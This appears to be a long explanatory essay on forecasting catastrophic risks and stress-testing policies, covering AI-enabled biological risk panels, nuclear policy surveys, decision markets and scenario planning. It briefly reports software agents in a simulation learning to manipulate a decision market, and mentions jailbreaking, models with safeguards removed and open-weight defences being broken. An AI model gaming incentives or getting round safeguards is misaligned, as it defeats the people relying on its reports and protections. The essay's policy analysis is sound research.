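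| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of genetic material | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to keep their best models proprietary and stop users from "jailbreaking" them, or tricking them into giving help they should refuse. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. Someone trying to build a virus would then have trouble getting both instructions and materials. The median expert expected these measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Because that estimate covers the whole package, a government can't tell from it what a screening law would achieve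 if AI companies did nothing.

The figure in the table's second row is higher than the one in the third, which is odd because a high score on a written test seems much further from an epidemic than half the population being able to make a live virus. The gap is small and may be noise, or the experts may have thought that a model with that score could help with worse viruses than influenza. Still, the odd ordering is a reason not to read much into differences of a quarter of a percentage point.

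The Institute says the superforecasters gave similar answers about how AI capabilities would change the risk. Both groups also expected those capabilities to arrive later than they did. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already did so when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested it in April 2025.

### A forecast checked against a trial

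A randomised trial gives forecasters a rare chance to check their predictions about cause and effect, because one group gets the treatment and a similar group does not. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, ran such a trial in 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and a stocked laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Some participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use LLMs, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

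In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a new panel's predictions of what share of each group would complete all three tasks. The panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
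| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel expected LLMs to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Based on the percentages, about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the panel expected. The superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

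Forecasters made opposite mistakes in the two studies. They expected AI to pass a test later than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Someone who knew only about the first mistake might have raised every estimate of biological risk, which would have made the overestimate of laboratory help worse.

This panel also estimated the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, defined as one caused by humans that killed 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the panel said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. A policy that is well worth its cost if the risk is 1 per cent may be a poor use of money if it is 0.005 per cent.

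The repeated median is also surprising because the first panel had said that the risk would be 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. AI had done that before the second panel began, yet the second panel's estimate for the same year was 0.3 per cent. The panels had different members, and many in the second may not have known about the test. The first panel may also have taken such an early success as a sign that AI was advancing much faster in general. If so, its 1.5 per cent estimate partly reflected the risk from that faster progress, rather than only the effect of AI matching the virologists.

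Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that 25 per cent of people with LLMs and 5 per cent of those without succeeded in a future trial, the median rose to 0.7 per cent. So the panel thought that a fivefold gain in beginners' skill would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. Nobody has tested this belief about how much skill affects the risk, although the trial did test the panel's beliefs about skill itself.

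The forecasters' answers were much closer together in the second survey, but by then they had also seen one another's estimates. They may have converged because they shared evidence, but people also move towards a group's opinion when the group is wrong.

### Six policies against nuclear war

The Institute had already used the method on nuclear weapons. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. In a second survey, nearly all of them estimated how much each of six policies would change that risk, and how likely governments were to adopt each policy if the decision came within three years.

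| Policy | Reduction in risk: experts | Reduction in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| "Failsafe" reviews of how weapons might go off by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
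| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president can no longer order a launch alone | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The two groups disagreed more in absolute terms than in percentage terms. Their estimates of how much the network would reduce the risk, 25 and 15 per cent, were fairly close, but the experts started from a risk five times as high. The median expert therefore expected the network to remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, and the median superforecaster only 0.1. The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them expected it to remove 0.02 points or less, and a quarter expected 4.4 points or more.

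Asking about the whole package shows whether people think the policies overlap. If the policies worked independently, the experts' median estimates for each one would imply a combined reduction of about 65 per cent, more than the 50 per cent they gave for the package. The superforecasters' medians would imply 36 per cent, less than the 42 per cent they gave. This suggests that the experts saw more overlap than the superforecasters did, though the check is rough because medians of different questions don't combine exactly.

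Forecasters' written reasons may be as useful as their estimates. Supporters of the network cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that leaders need to reach each other quickly. Sceptics answered that some governments have not used the hotlines they already have, and might use a new one to spread false information. Eight per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters expected the limit on the president's authority to raise the risk, because it would slow America down in a crisis and make its threats less credible.

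The network's success depends largely on whether leaders in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang would answer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that very few participants came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, so the panel had the same problem as the Americans in RAND's exercises who had to guess what Ukraine would do.

The study also allows a rough estimate of what it would cost to save a life by campaigning for a policy. Participants estimated how likely adoption would be if a nonprofit spent 500 million dollars campaigning for it. For the network, the median expert's estimate rose from 15 to 25 per cent. Multiplying that 10-point increase by the 0.85-point reduction in risk from adoption gives a reduction of 0.085 percentage points. With at least 10 million lives at stake, that saves about 8,500 lives on average, at roughly 59,000 dollars each. The superforecasters' medians give about 800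 lives, at 625,000 dollars each. These calculations treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs and assume that the network would reduce risk by the same amount whether or not the campaign caused its adoption.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Williams and colleagues told participants to count only changes in risk that a policy would cause. For an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, participants could count any reduction in risk from having fewer weapons to use, but had to ignore any improvement in relations that signing it would reveal.

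Suppose a government faces a threat that may be high or low, and has a policy that halves the risk in either case.

| | High threat | Low threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this level of threat | 30% | 70% |
| Risk of disaster without the policy | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster with the policy | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the government adopts the policy | 80% | 10% |

The government adopts the policy in 24 per cent of all futures because the threat is high (0.3 × 0.8), and in another 7 per cent although the threat is low (0.7 × 0.1). So in about 77 per cent of the futures with the policy, the threat is high. Among the futures without it, the figure is about 9 per cent. A forecaster who knows everything in the table except the level of the threat should therefore say

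P(disaster | policy) = (0.24 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.01) / 0.31 = 8.0%

P(disaster | no policy) = (0.06 × 0.20 + 0.63 × 0.02) / 0.69 = 3.6%

Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who read them as the policy's effect would conclude that it more than doubles the risk. Imposing the policy regardless of the threat, which is what "do" means, gives a different comparison:

P(disaster | do(policy)) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7%

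P(disaster | do(no policy)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 7.4%

The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose that governments adopt it 10 per cent of the time when the threat is high and 80 per cent when it is low, as they might with a treaty that only friendly countries sign. The forecasts are then 1.5 per cent with the policy and 13.9 per cent without it, so the policy seems to remove nearly nine-tenths of the risk when it actually removes half. A policy that did nothing would seem to remove almost four-fifths.

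AI policy could easily produce the first pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The same panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Governments will presumably be more likely to do that if progress is rapid. Catastrophes might then be more common in futures with restrictions than in futures without them, even if every restriction reduced the risk.

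The first nuclear survey asked ordinary conditional questions about events, so its answers don't directly measure how much preventing an event would reduce the risk. The median expert saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe if it did at 2.3 times the overall risk. Treated as one person's beliefs, these numbers imply that the risk in futures without an invasion is about 43 per cent lower than the overall risk. Deterring an invasion might reduce the risk by less than that, because an invasion would also be a sign that relations between China and America were already very bad, and a deterrent might not improve them.

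The distinction also matters for deciding which conditions to ask about. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to generate 75 forecasting questions about the risks from AI. They were looking for informative questions, whose answers forecasters would learn a lot from. A falling barometer is very informative about storms, but holding its needle up would not prevent one. Someone choosing a policy needs to ask about conditions that can change the outcome, which may not be the most informative ones.

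The biological study avoids part of the problem because the experts assumed the same AI capability with and without safeguards. The gap between 1.25 and 0.4 per cent therefore isn't merely a result of governments acting when AI becomes dangerous. But the futures with and without safeguards may differ in other ways. A country that requires DNA companies to screen orders may also have better-run laboratories, in which case the forecasts would exaggerate the law's effect. Or it may have passed the law after a narrow escape, in which case they would understate it. We can't tell from the forecasts which of these futures the experts had in mind.

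### Betting on the result

Forecasters can also bet on a policy's results in a conditional prediction market. One contract might pay 100 dollars if the government adopts the policy and a disaster follows, with all bets refunded if the government doesn't adopt it. A second contract would pay if a disaster happens without the policy, with bets refunded if the policy is adopted. The price of each contract, in dollars, is roughly the traders' estimate of the risk in that case, in per cent.

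The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes how this would work. Each possible action has its own market, and the decision-maker uses the prices to pick the action with the best predicted result, then cancels the other markets. Hanson would extend this to government in a system he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it.

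One objection is that the prices reflect both the policy's effect and the reasons for adopting it. In the example, traders who don't know the level of the threat would pay about $8.00 for the first contract and $3.60 for the second. A government that treated the price difference as the policy's effect would reject a policy that halves the risk.

Those prices assume that ministers decide using what they know about the threat. If ministers followed only the prices, adopting the policy would no longer reveal anything about the threat, and the prices should move to 3.7 and 7.4 dollars. So the problem is worse when a government uses a market as one source of advice than when the prices determine the decision. This is only a partial solution, because traders would have to believe that ministers would keep to the rule, and a government with secret warning of an attack probably wouldn't.

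Even if nobody had secrets, forecasters could still gain by misreporting their beliefs. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire one of two developers and runs a market on whether each would finish a project on time. The prices imply a 60 per cent chance for A and 80 per cent for B. An expert thinks A's true chance is 70 per cent and B's price is right. If the expert honestly raises A's price to 70 per cent, the manager still hires B, cancels A's market and pays the expert nothing. The expert can earn more by also pushing B's price below 70 per cent, so that the manager hires A and pays the expert for correcting A's price. The company ends up with the worse developer because the market pays only for forecasts about the developer who is hired.

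The example is troubling because the expert has a motive to distort the prices despite not caring which developer gets the job. A company with a stake in a law would have such a motive even without this trick.

### Separating the effect from the selection

One remedy is to ask about the policy as if someone had imposed it from outside, as the nuclear survey did. This is easy in a survey but hard in a market, because a contract can pay out only on what actually happens, and governments rarely adopt policies for no reason. Even in a survey, it is hard to know whether respondents followed the instruction. Someone asked to imagine the United States and Russia signing a treaty may also imagine that the two countries have become less hostile.

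Forecasters can also give separate answers for each state of the threat. In the example they would say 10 and 20 per cent for a high threat and 1 and 2 per cent for a low one. The researcher then weights these by how likely each state is, whatever the government does:

P(H | do(policy)) = P(H | policy, high) × P(high) + P(H | policy, low) × P(low)

This gives the correct 3.7 per cent, and the same sum without the policy gives 7.4. This method works only if the states capture everything that affects both adoption and disaster. Suppose the forecasters have to condition on an intelligence rating that is right 80 per cent of the time instead of the threat itself, while the government acts on the true threat. The corrected estimates are then 6.8 per cent with the policy and 4.1 without it. Conditioning on the rating has reduced the error, but the policy still looks harmful.

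The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. If the government flips a coin to choose whether to adopt the policy, the threat is high in 30 per cent of cases both with and without the policy, so comparing ordinary conditional forecasts for those cases gives an estimate of the policy's effect. A market could cancel all bets on decisions that weren't made by coin flip.

Chen and colleagues reach the same remedy from the problem of dishonest experts. They prove that a decision market can make honesty the best policy for every forecast only if each action has some chance of happening, however bad it looks. The market also has to divide each payment by the chance of the action taken:

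payment = ordinary score / probability of the action taken

Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time, and that the expert's correction about A is worth 9 dollars. If the expert is honest, A has a 10 per cent chance of getting the job, in which case the expert receives 90 dollars. If the expert lies about B, A's chance rises to 90 per cent, but the expert then receives only 10 dollars. Both are worth 9 dollars on average, so the expert no longer earns more on A by lying. The lie also now loses money on average, because B may still get the job, and the market would then multiply the penalty for the false forecast by ten.

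*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a simulation in which software agents learned to bet by trial and error. The agents quickly learned to report accurately when decisions were partly random. When the action that looked best was always chosen, they learned to manipulate the market, though the decisions were often surprisingly good anyway. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who can't make decisions partly at random, but software agents in a simple game may not find all the ways to manipulate a market that a trader with a lot of money at stake would.

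A small amount of randomness adds little risk on average. If a coin settled 5 per cent of decisions about the policy in the example, the government would go without it in 2.5 per cent of cases, which would add about 0.09 percentage points to the risk. The payments are a bigger problem, because the market has to multiply them by 40 when the action taken had a 2.5 per cent chance. Chen and colleagues show that the most the market's sponsor could lose grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. The political problem would be worse still, because no minister would want to explain after an epidemic that a coin toss had left the country without DNA screening.

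Randomizing is more realistic for smaller decisions that a government makes many times, such as which laboratories to inspect this year, than for an arms treaty, which happens once or not at all. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues also describe a simpler arrangement, in which the decision-maker asks a single expert to recommend an action. That may lead to a good choice, but it doesn't produce an estimate of how much risk the policy would remove.

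### Forecasts that nobody can score

Williams and colleagues point out that the evidence of superforecasters' skill comes mainly from forecasts one to six months ahead, and that evidence of their accuracy over long periods is limited. Skill at short-range forecasts does not guarantee accuracy about 2045, let alone about how 2045 would differ with and without a policy. The laboratory trial directly tested a narrower skill, estimating the effect of a treatment, and the panel overestimated that effect by a wide margin.

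A forecast that depends on a choice governments don't make can never be checked. If they introduce all the safeguards and AI does enable half of non-experts to make influenza, there will eventually be some evidence about the 0.4 per cent forecast but none about the 1.25 per cent forecast. The estimated benefit is the difference between the two, so a forecaster could be very accurate about everything that happens and still be wrong about what the policy achieved.

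When a disaster is rare, even the forecast whose condition is met is hard to check. If the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.4 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is about 96 per cent. If the annual risk is 1.25 per cent, the chance is still about 88 per cent, so ten years without an epidemic would hardly help anyone decide which estimate was better.

"Reciprocal scoring" rewards people for predicting what others in the study will say, which gives them a reason to think hard about questions that have no answer yet. Williams and colleagues asked every participant to predict the median expert's estimate of the chance of nuclear catastrophe and of several events before 2030. They cite research in which forecasts rewarded this way were as accurate as forecasts scored against the truth. But if the experts share a mistake, as the virologists apparently did about beginners in a laboratory,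 the method rewards people for predicting the mistake. The nuclear study also didn't apply it to the policies, so participants' scores didn't depend on whether they said the communications network would remove 25 per cent of the risk or 5 per cent.

A more promising approach is to score forecasts about the links in the chain that can be tested soon. Testers could send disguised orders for dangerous sequences to DNA companies that screen orders and to companies that don't, then count how many orders each group fills. Forecasters could predict both counts beforehand, as they did for the laboratory trial. Those who did well would deserve more weight when they estimated a screening law's effect. They would still have to guess how many real attackers would place such an order, and how many would find another supplier.

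## Does a policy that works in one scenario work in others?

A law that makes DNA companies screen their orders might stop most would-be attackers in a future where only a few companies can make long pieces of DNA, but it would do much less in a future where laboratories print their own. Planners would miss this if they tested the law only in the first future, so they often test a policy against several scenarios and compare the results.

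### The stress-testing grid

The UK government's Futures Toolkit, a set of guides for officials, includes *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), a blank form for testing policies against scenarios. The form has rows for four policy options and columns for four scenarios. Officials mark each cell "robust", "modify" or "will not work".

A companion worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), describes a workshop for filling in the grid. The workshop lasts just under two and a half hours, including one hour for the testing. Ideally each scenario has its own group, which then has about 15 minutes per policy if there are four policies. The facilitator reminds the groups to keep to the logic of their scenario and not to change it to make a policy work better. The groups then combine their verdicts and pick the most and least successful policies.

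Without that rule, a policy's supporters could make it appear to work by changing the scenario. But the rule also means that the grid can't test whether a policy would prevent the scenario. For example, a group whose scenario begins with an AI race already under way may well write "will not work" beside a treaty meant to stop the race from starting.

The worksheet also uses the verdict "redundant" where the form uses "will not work", and these are very different findings. A fire brigade is redundant in a year without fires, which is no reason to close it, but a fire brigade without water doesn't work. Officials would do better to keep both verdicts.

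### Twenty policies in five AI futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has used its own AI scenarios to look for policies that would help Europe whatever happens. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five futures, each with two possible endings:

- In Plateau, progress slows and open-weight models spread.
- In Big AI, a few companies control the best systems.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China compete and neglect safety.
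- In Diplomacy, a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
- In Takeoff, AI systems fully automate AI research.

CFG's *AI Preparedness* started with a longlist of more than forty policies. Seven staff members separately scored each policy from 1 to 3 on urgency, political feasibility and how difficult it would be to carry out. They also judged how it would perform in each future, said how confident they were in recommending it, and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies, including a single European capital market, AI-powered cyber defence and an international research institute modelled on CERN. If three or more staff members saw a significant downside in particular futures, CFG flagged the policy as potentially controversial but did not automatically reject it.

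One of the twenty is funding for research to harden AI models, especially open-weight ones, so that people can't easily remove their safeguards. CFG rates this as very urgent and difficult. It describes the value of the research in each future as follows:

| Future | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Critical | Open-weight models are everywhere, so misuse grows |
| Arms Race | Essential | Competitors give safety research a low priority |
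| Takeoff | Highly valuable | People have to manage very capable systems |
| Diplomacy | Not graded | The research gives countries something to cooperate on |
| Big AI | Less urgent | Restrictions already limit access to open-weight models |

These verdicts show how much Europe would want hardened models in each future, but not whether the research would succeed. CFG says it may be technically impossible to fully prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download. If so, the policy fails in all five futures, and comparing them won't reveal that failure.

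In one ending of CFG's Plateau scenario, a company releases a powerful open-weight model hardened with new defences against tampering. A research collective breaks them by December 2027, and uncensored versions of the model set off a wave of automated hacking. In the other ending, large companies and essential services have good cyber defences, and nobody uses AI to make a new biological weapon. Hardening therefore fails in the ending where Europe needs it most and matters less in the other. Calling it "critical in Plateau" oversimplifies the two endings, though one could take the failure as a reason to spend more on the research sooner.

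CFG also left out policies that are useful in only one future. This can weaken the set as a whole. A traveller who packs only things that are useful in any weather will leave behind both an umbrella and sun cream. Similarly, several specialised policies may protect a country better than the same number of general ones, if it can afford them all.

The twenty policies also depend on one another. For example, the research institute would need a lot of computing power, and the special zones that CFG proposes for data centres are partly meant to provide it. CFG therefore warns governments against adopting only some of the policies. But its staff scored the policies one at a time, and CFG acknowledges that the scores don't capture these connections. It gives three of the policies the lowest score for political feasibility. If each of the three had a 40 per cent chance of adoption, independently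 of the others, the chance of all three being adopted would be about 6 per cent. It would be useful to know how well the other seventeen would work without them.

### Regret

Words like "critical" and "robust" don't show how much a government would lose by choosing the wrong policy. Decision theorists measure this as regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same scenario:

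regret = the policy's loss − the smallest loss any available policy would have in that scenario

Suppose planners fear scenario A but think B and C are also possible. They have three policies to choose from and have estimated the losses under each, in billions of pounds.

| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
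| Policy 1 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Policy 2 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Policy 3 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

Planners who tested the policies only against the scenario they feared would choose policy 1, and would lose 60 or 70 billion if one of the other scenarios happened instead. Policy 2 is never more than 20 billion worse than the best choice. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is policy 2.

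Regret also helps to distinguish a bad policy from a bad scenario. Every policy loses at least 40 billion in C, so a workshop might mark each one "modify" or "will not work" in that scenario. But policy 2 has no regret in C because no other policy on the list does better. Regret depends on which policies are listed, so if planners have overlooked one that would lose only 5 billion in C, policy 2's true regret there is 35 billion.

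Another approach is to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, which requires probabilities. If A has probability p and the other two scenarios are equally likely, the expected losses are

policy 1: 65 − 55p

policy 2: 35 − 5p

policy 3: 30 + 30p

Policy 1 has the lowest expected loss only if the probability of A exceeds 0.6. Policy 3 has the lowest if that probability is below about 0.14, and policy 2 has the lowest in between.

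The analysis so far assumes that no policy can change how likely each scenario is. Suppose instead that A has a 50 per cent chance under policies 1 and 2 but a 5 per cent chance under policy 3. The expected losses are then 37.5 billion for policy 1, 32.5 billion for policy 2 and 31.5 billion for policy 3. Policy 3 is now the best choice, although it does worst of the three if A happens. A regret table can't show this because it compares policies within each scenario. Planners who want to prevent A have to estimate separately how each policy changes A's probability.

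### Searching for the futures in which a policy fails

With only three scenarios, planners can easily miss the future in which their policy fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a way to search for it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Their method, robust decision making, is for situations of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to results. Instead of writing scenarios and then seeing how a policy does in them, analysts start with the policy and use a computer to find the futures that break it:

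1. Choose a policy and decide what would count as failure.
2. List the uncertain inputs and give each a range.
3. Run a computer model thousands of times with different combinations of inputs.
4. Look for conditions that the failures have in common.
5. Change the policy to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

For the fourth step, analysts can use an algorithm that looks for a simple description of the futures in which the policy fails, such as "rainfall drops by more than 10 per cent and demand grows by more than 20 per cent". Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. If 250 futures fit the description and the policy fails in 160 of them, the description covers 80 per cent of the failures, and 64 per cent of the futures that fit it are failures. The planners can then write a scenario around those conditions, because most of the policy's failures occur under them.

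RAND used the method to study the Colorado River, which supplies water to tens of millions of people. In *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013), David Groves and colleagues tested the river's existing management in 23,508 futures. Each future combined one of 1,959 sequences of river flow with one of six projections of demand and one of two assumptions about how managers would operate the reservoirs.

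Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, was vulnerable if the Colorado River's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres.) The upstream states were vulnerable to delivering too little water to the downstream states, but only under harsher conditions, with a long-term average below 13.8 million and an eight-year drought averaging below 11.2 million.

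Conditions in line with the river's recent history were enough to threaten Lake Mead, whereas the upstream failure required a decline beyond anything in the recent record. So the planners could see that Lake Mead needed attention even if they disagreed about how much the climate would change. Groves and colleagues then tested packages of measures, such as conservation and desalination, which the model introduced only when warning signs appeared.

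The share of futures in which a policy fails depends on how many futures of each kind a study tests, so it is not the probability that the policy will fail. The Colorado study's flow sequences included 1,244 that replayed past flows reconstructed from tree rings and 112 that came from climate models. A simple count of failures would give the tree-ring sequences about eleven times as much weight as the climate-model sequences.

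The method also needs a model that runs quickly and is trusted. Hydrologists have such models for rivers, but none exists for a race between the United States and China to build advanced AI. Researchers could still use a computer to test a policy against thousands of combinations of guesses about the race and describe precisely when it fails, but that description would be no more reliable than the guesses.

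### Rating government capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of robust decision making to AI crises but replace the computer model with human judgement. They cover four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. If several fitted, they chose the most severe.

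They also listed 65 capabilities that a government might need, such as the ability to contain an AI system that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, a rater answers five questions:

1. Does the scenario create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How effective would it be, from 1 to 3?
5. How harmful would its side effects be, from 1 to 3?

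Governments can then apply different rules to the same ratings. A lenient rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective without severe side effects. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability would change the course of the crisis.

The pilot, published in August 2026, covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. A government with money for only one of these would have to choose between helping a little in most crises and a lot in about a third of them.

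Mengesha and colleagues call the lenient rule "no-regret", but a capability that passes it may not have zero regret in the decision-theoretic sense. A capability can pass even if it does significant harm and another would have worked much better.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters considered 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If a government had an independent 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of having all 12. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government with just some of them may effectively have nothing, though they say they don't hold the results strongly. Their suggestion would be very important if true, but it depends on a few people's judgements about crises that have never happened.

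Most of these capabilities are for responding to a crisis, so the ratings mainly test preparedness. They could still guide prevention if future raters also asked whether a capability, such as checking what AI developers are doing, would stop the crisis from starting.

### Language models that rewrite scenarios

Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, even with one rater for each. Two studies led by Julia Barnett of Northwestern University show how language models could do some of this work.

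Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write short stories set in the United States in 2029 about harms that generative AI might do to news and its readers. They then gave it the text of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which sets transparency rules such as labels on some AI-generated content, and had it rewrite each story as if the law were in force. After removing stories that didn't show the intended harm, they had 117 pairs covering 39 kinds of harm. They recruited 234 people in the United States to rate the stories from 1 to 5, with six people rating both versions in each pair.

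The original stories had an average severity of 3.66, and the law reduced this by 0.38 points. The largest drops were for copyright problems (0.89) and loss of autonomy (0.72). The ratings did not change significantly for harms to education, security or social cohesion. But education and security had only six pairs of stories each, so a modest change could easily have gone undetected.

One story was about a reader named Mary who felt trapped in one-sided political news. In the rewritten version, labels on AI-generated articles made her question what she read and look for opposing views written by people. The average severity fell from 4.67 to 2.67. In another story, a fake scandal drove a political candidate out of a race. In the version with the law, the article carried a label, and readers paid attention to fact-checkers.

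A government considering this law would need to know whether real readers behave as they do in GPT-4's story. The people who rated the stories may have been right that the second version was less severe, but their ratings only compare stories. They don't measure the law's effect, because nobody in the study observed readers with and without labels.

GPT-4 may also make a story more cheerful whenever it is told that a new law has passed. Researchers could check this by having it rewrite the same stories with an irrelevant law, such as one about parking. If severity fell by 0.3 points with the parking law too, most of the apparent benefit of Article 50 would have come from the rewriting.

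Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) extended the method from one law to combinations of many measures in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They studied political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism, using three stories for each. Ordinary people had already suggested measures against these harms, including 31 against manipulation. Since a government can adopt or reject each one, the measures against manipulation alone allow about two billion combinations.

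The researchers searched the possible packages with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random packages, scores them, combines parts of the better ones, makes a few random changes, and repeats. A package scored well if it reduced the harm in the stories, cost little and was popular. There were too many stories to pay people to read, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to predict how people would rate them.

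| What the search valued | Average number of measures | Average fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Only reducing harm | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm reduction twice as much as cost or popularity | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Popularity twice as much as harm reduction or cost | 2 | 1.19 |

Expanding a package from one measure to 11 reduced the predicted severity by only about another half point. When the search ignored cost, two-thirds of the resulting packages included at least one measure that the researchers considered illegal or technically impossible.

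Only 10 of the study's 62 measures appeared on the lists for more than one harm, and only one, that news publishers should fact-check all stories, appeared on all three. The search included it in 38 per cent of the packages against manipulation, 44 per cent of those against unemployment and 63 per cent of those against sensationalism.

o3-mini's severity ratings correlated well (0.79) with the average ratings that 109 people gave to a test set of 18 stories. But in the earlier data, individual raters hardly agreed with one another, with an average reliability of 0.07 where 1 would be perfect. The model may be good at predicting the average opinion of how bad a story sounds, but that opinion still isn't evidence about the policy. As Barnett and colleagues put it, their data capture "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation".

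One of the measures most often chosen against unemployment was that news publishers should not replace journalists with AI. If a language model adds this measure to a story about a journalist who loses her job to AI, the job loss more or less has to disappear. The story assumes that publishers comply, which is the most difficult part to achieve.

A search through so many packages will also tend to pick those that o3-mini rates too generously. Barnett and colleagues argue that any bias toward machine-written text shouldn't change the ranking because the scores are relative, but this is true only if the bias raises every package's score equally.

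They recommend using the method to decide which policies deserve proper study, and at 60 to 180 dollars a run it may well be a cheap way to draw up a shortlist. Someone could test whether the shortlist is better than guesswork by applying the method to past policies whose effects researchers have already measured.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

CFG gives its five futures no probabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues give their scenarios no weights. They point out that experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive. Planners who rely on a doubtful estimate can also leave out a danger entirely. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

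Probabilities can also make a close decision look clear. In the earlier example, if someone estimates a 62 per cent chance of A, policy 1 has an expected loss of 30.9 billion and policy 2 has 31.9 billion, so policy 1 seems better by 1 billion. If the true chance is 40 per cent, policy 1 is worse by 10 billion, ten times the gain planners expected from choosing it.

But leaving out probabilities can be just as misleading, because a remote scenario then counts as much as a likely one. Suppose someone adds a scenario D to the example, with a one-in-a-million chance, in which policies 1, 2 and 3 lose 20, 90 and 80 billion. Policy 2's worst regret rises from 20 to 70 billion. Policy 1 now has the smallest worst regret, at 50 billion, and the planners would switch to it because of a scenario that will almost certainly never happen.

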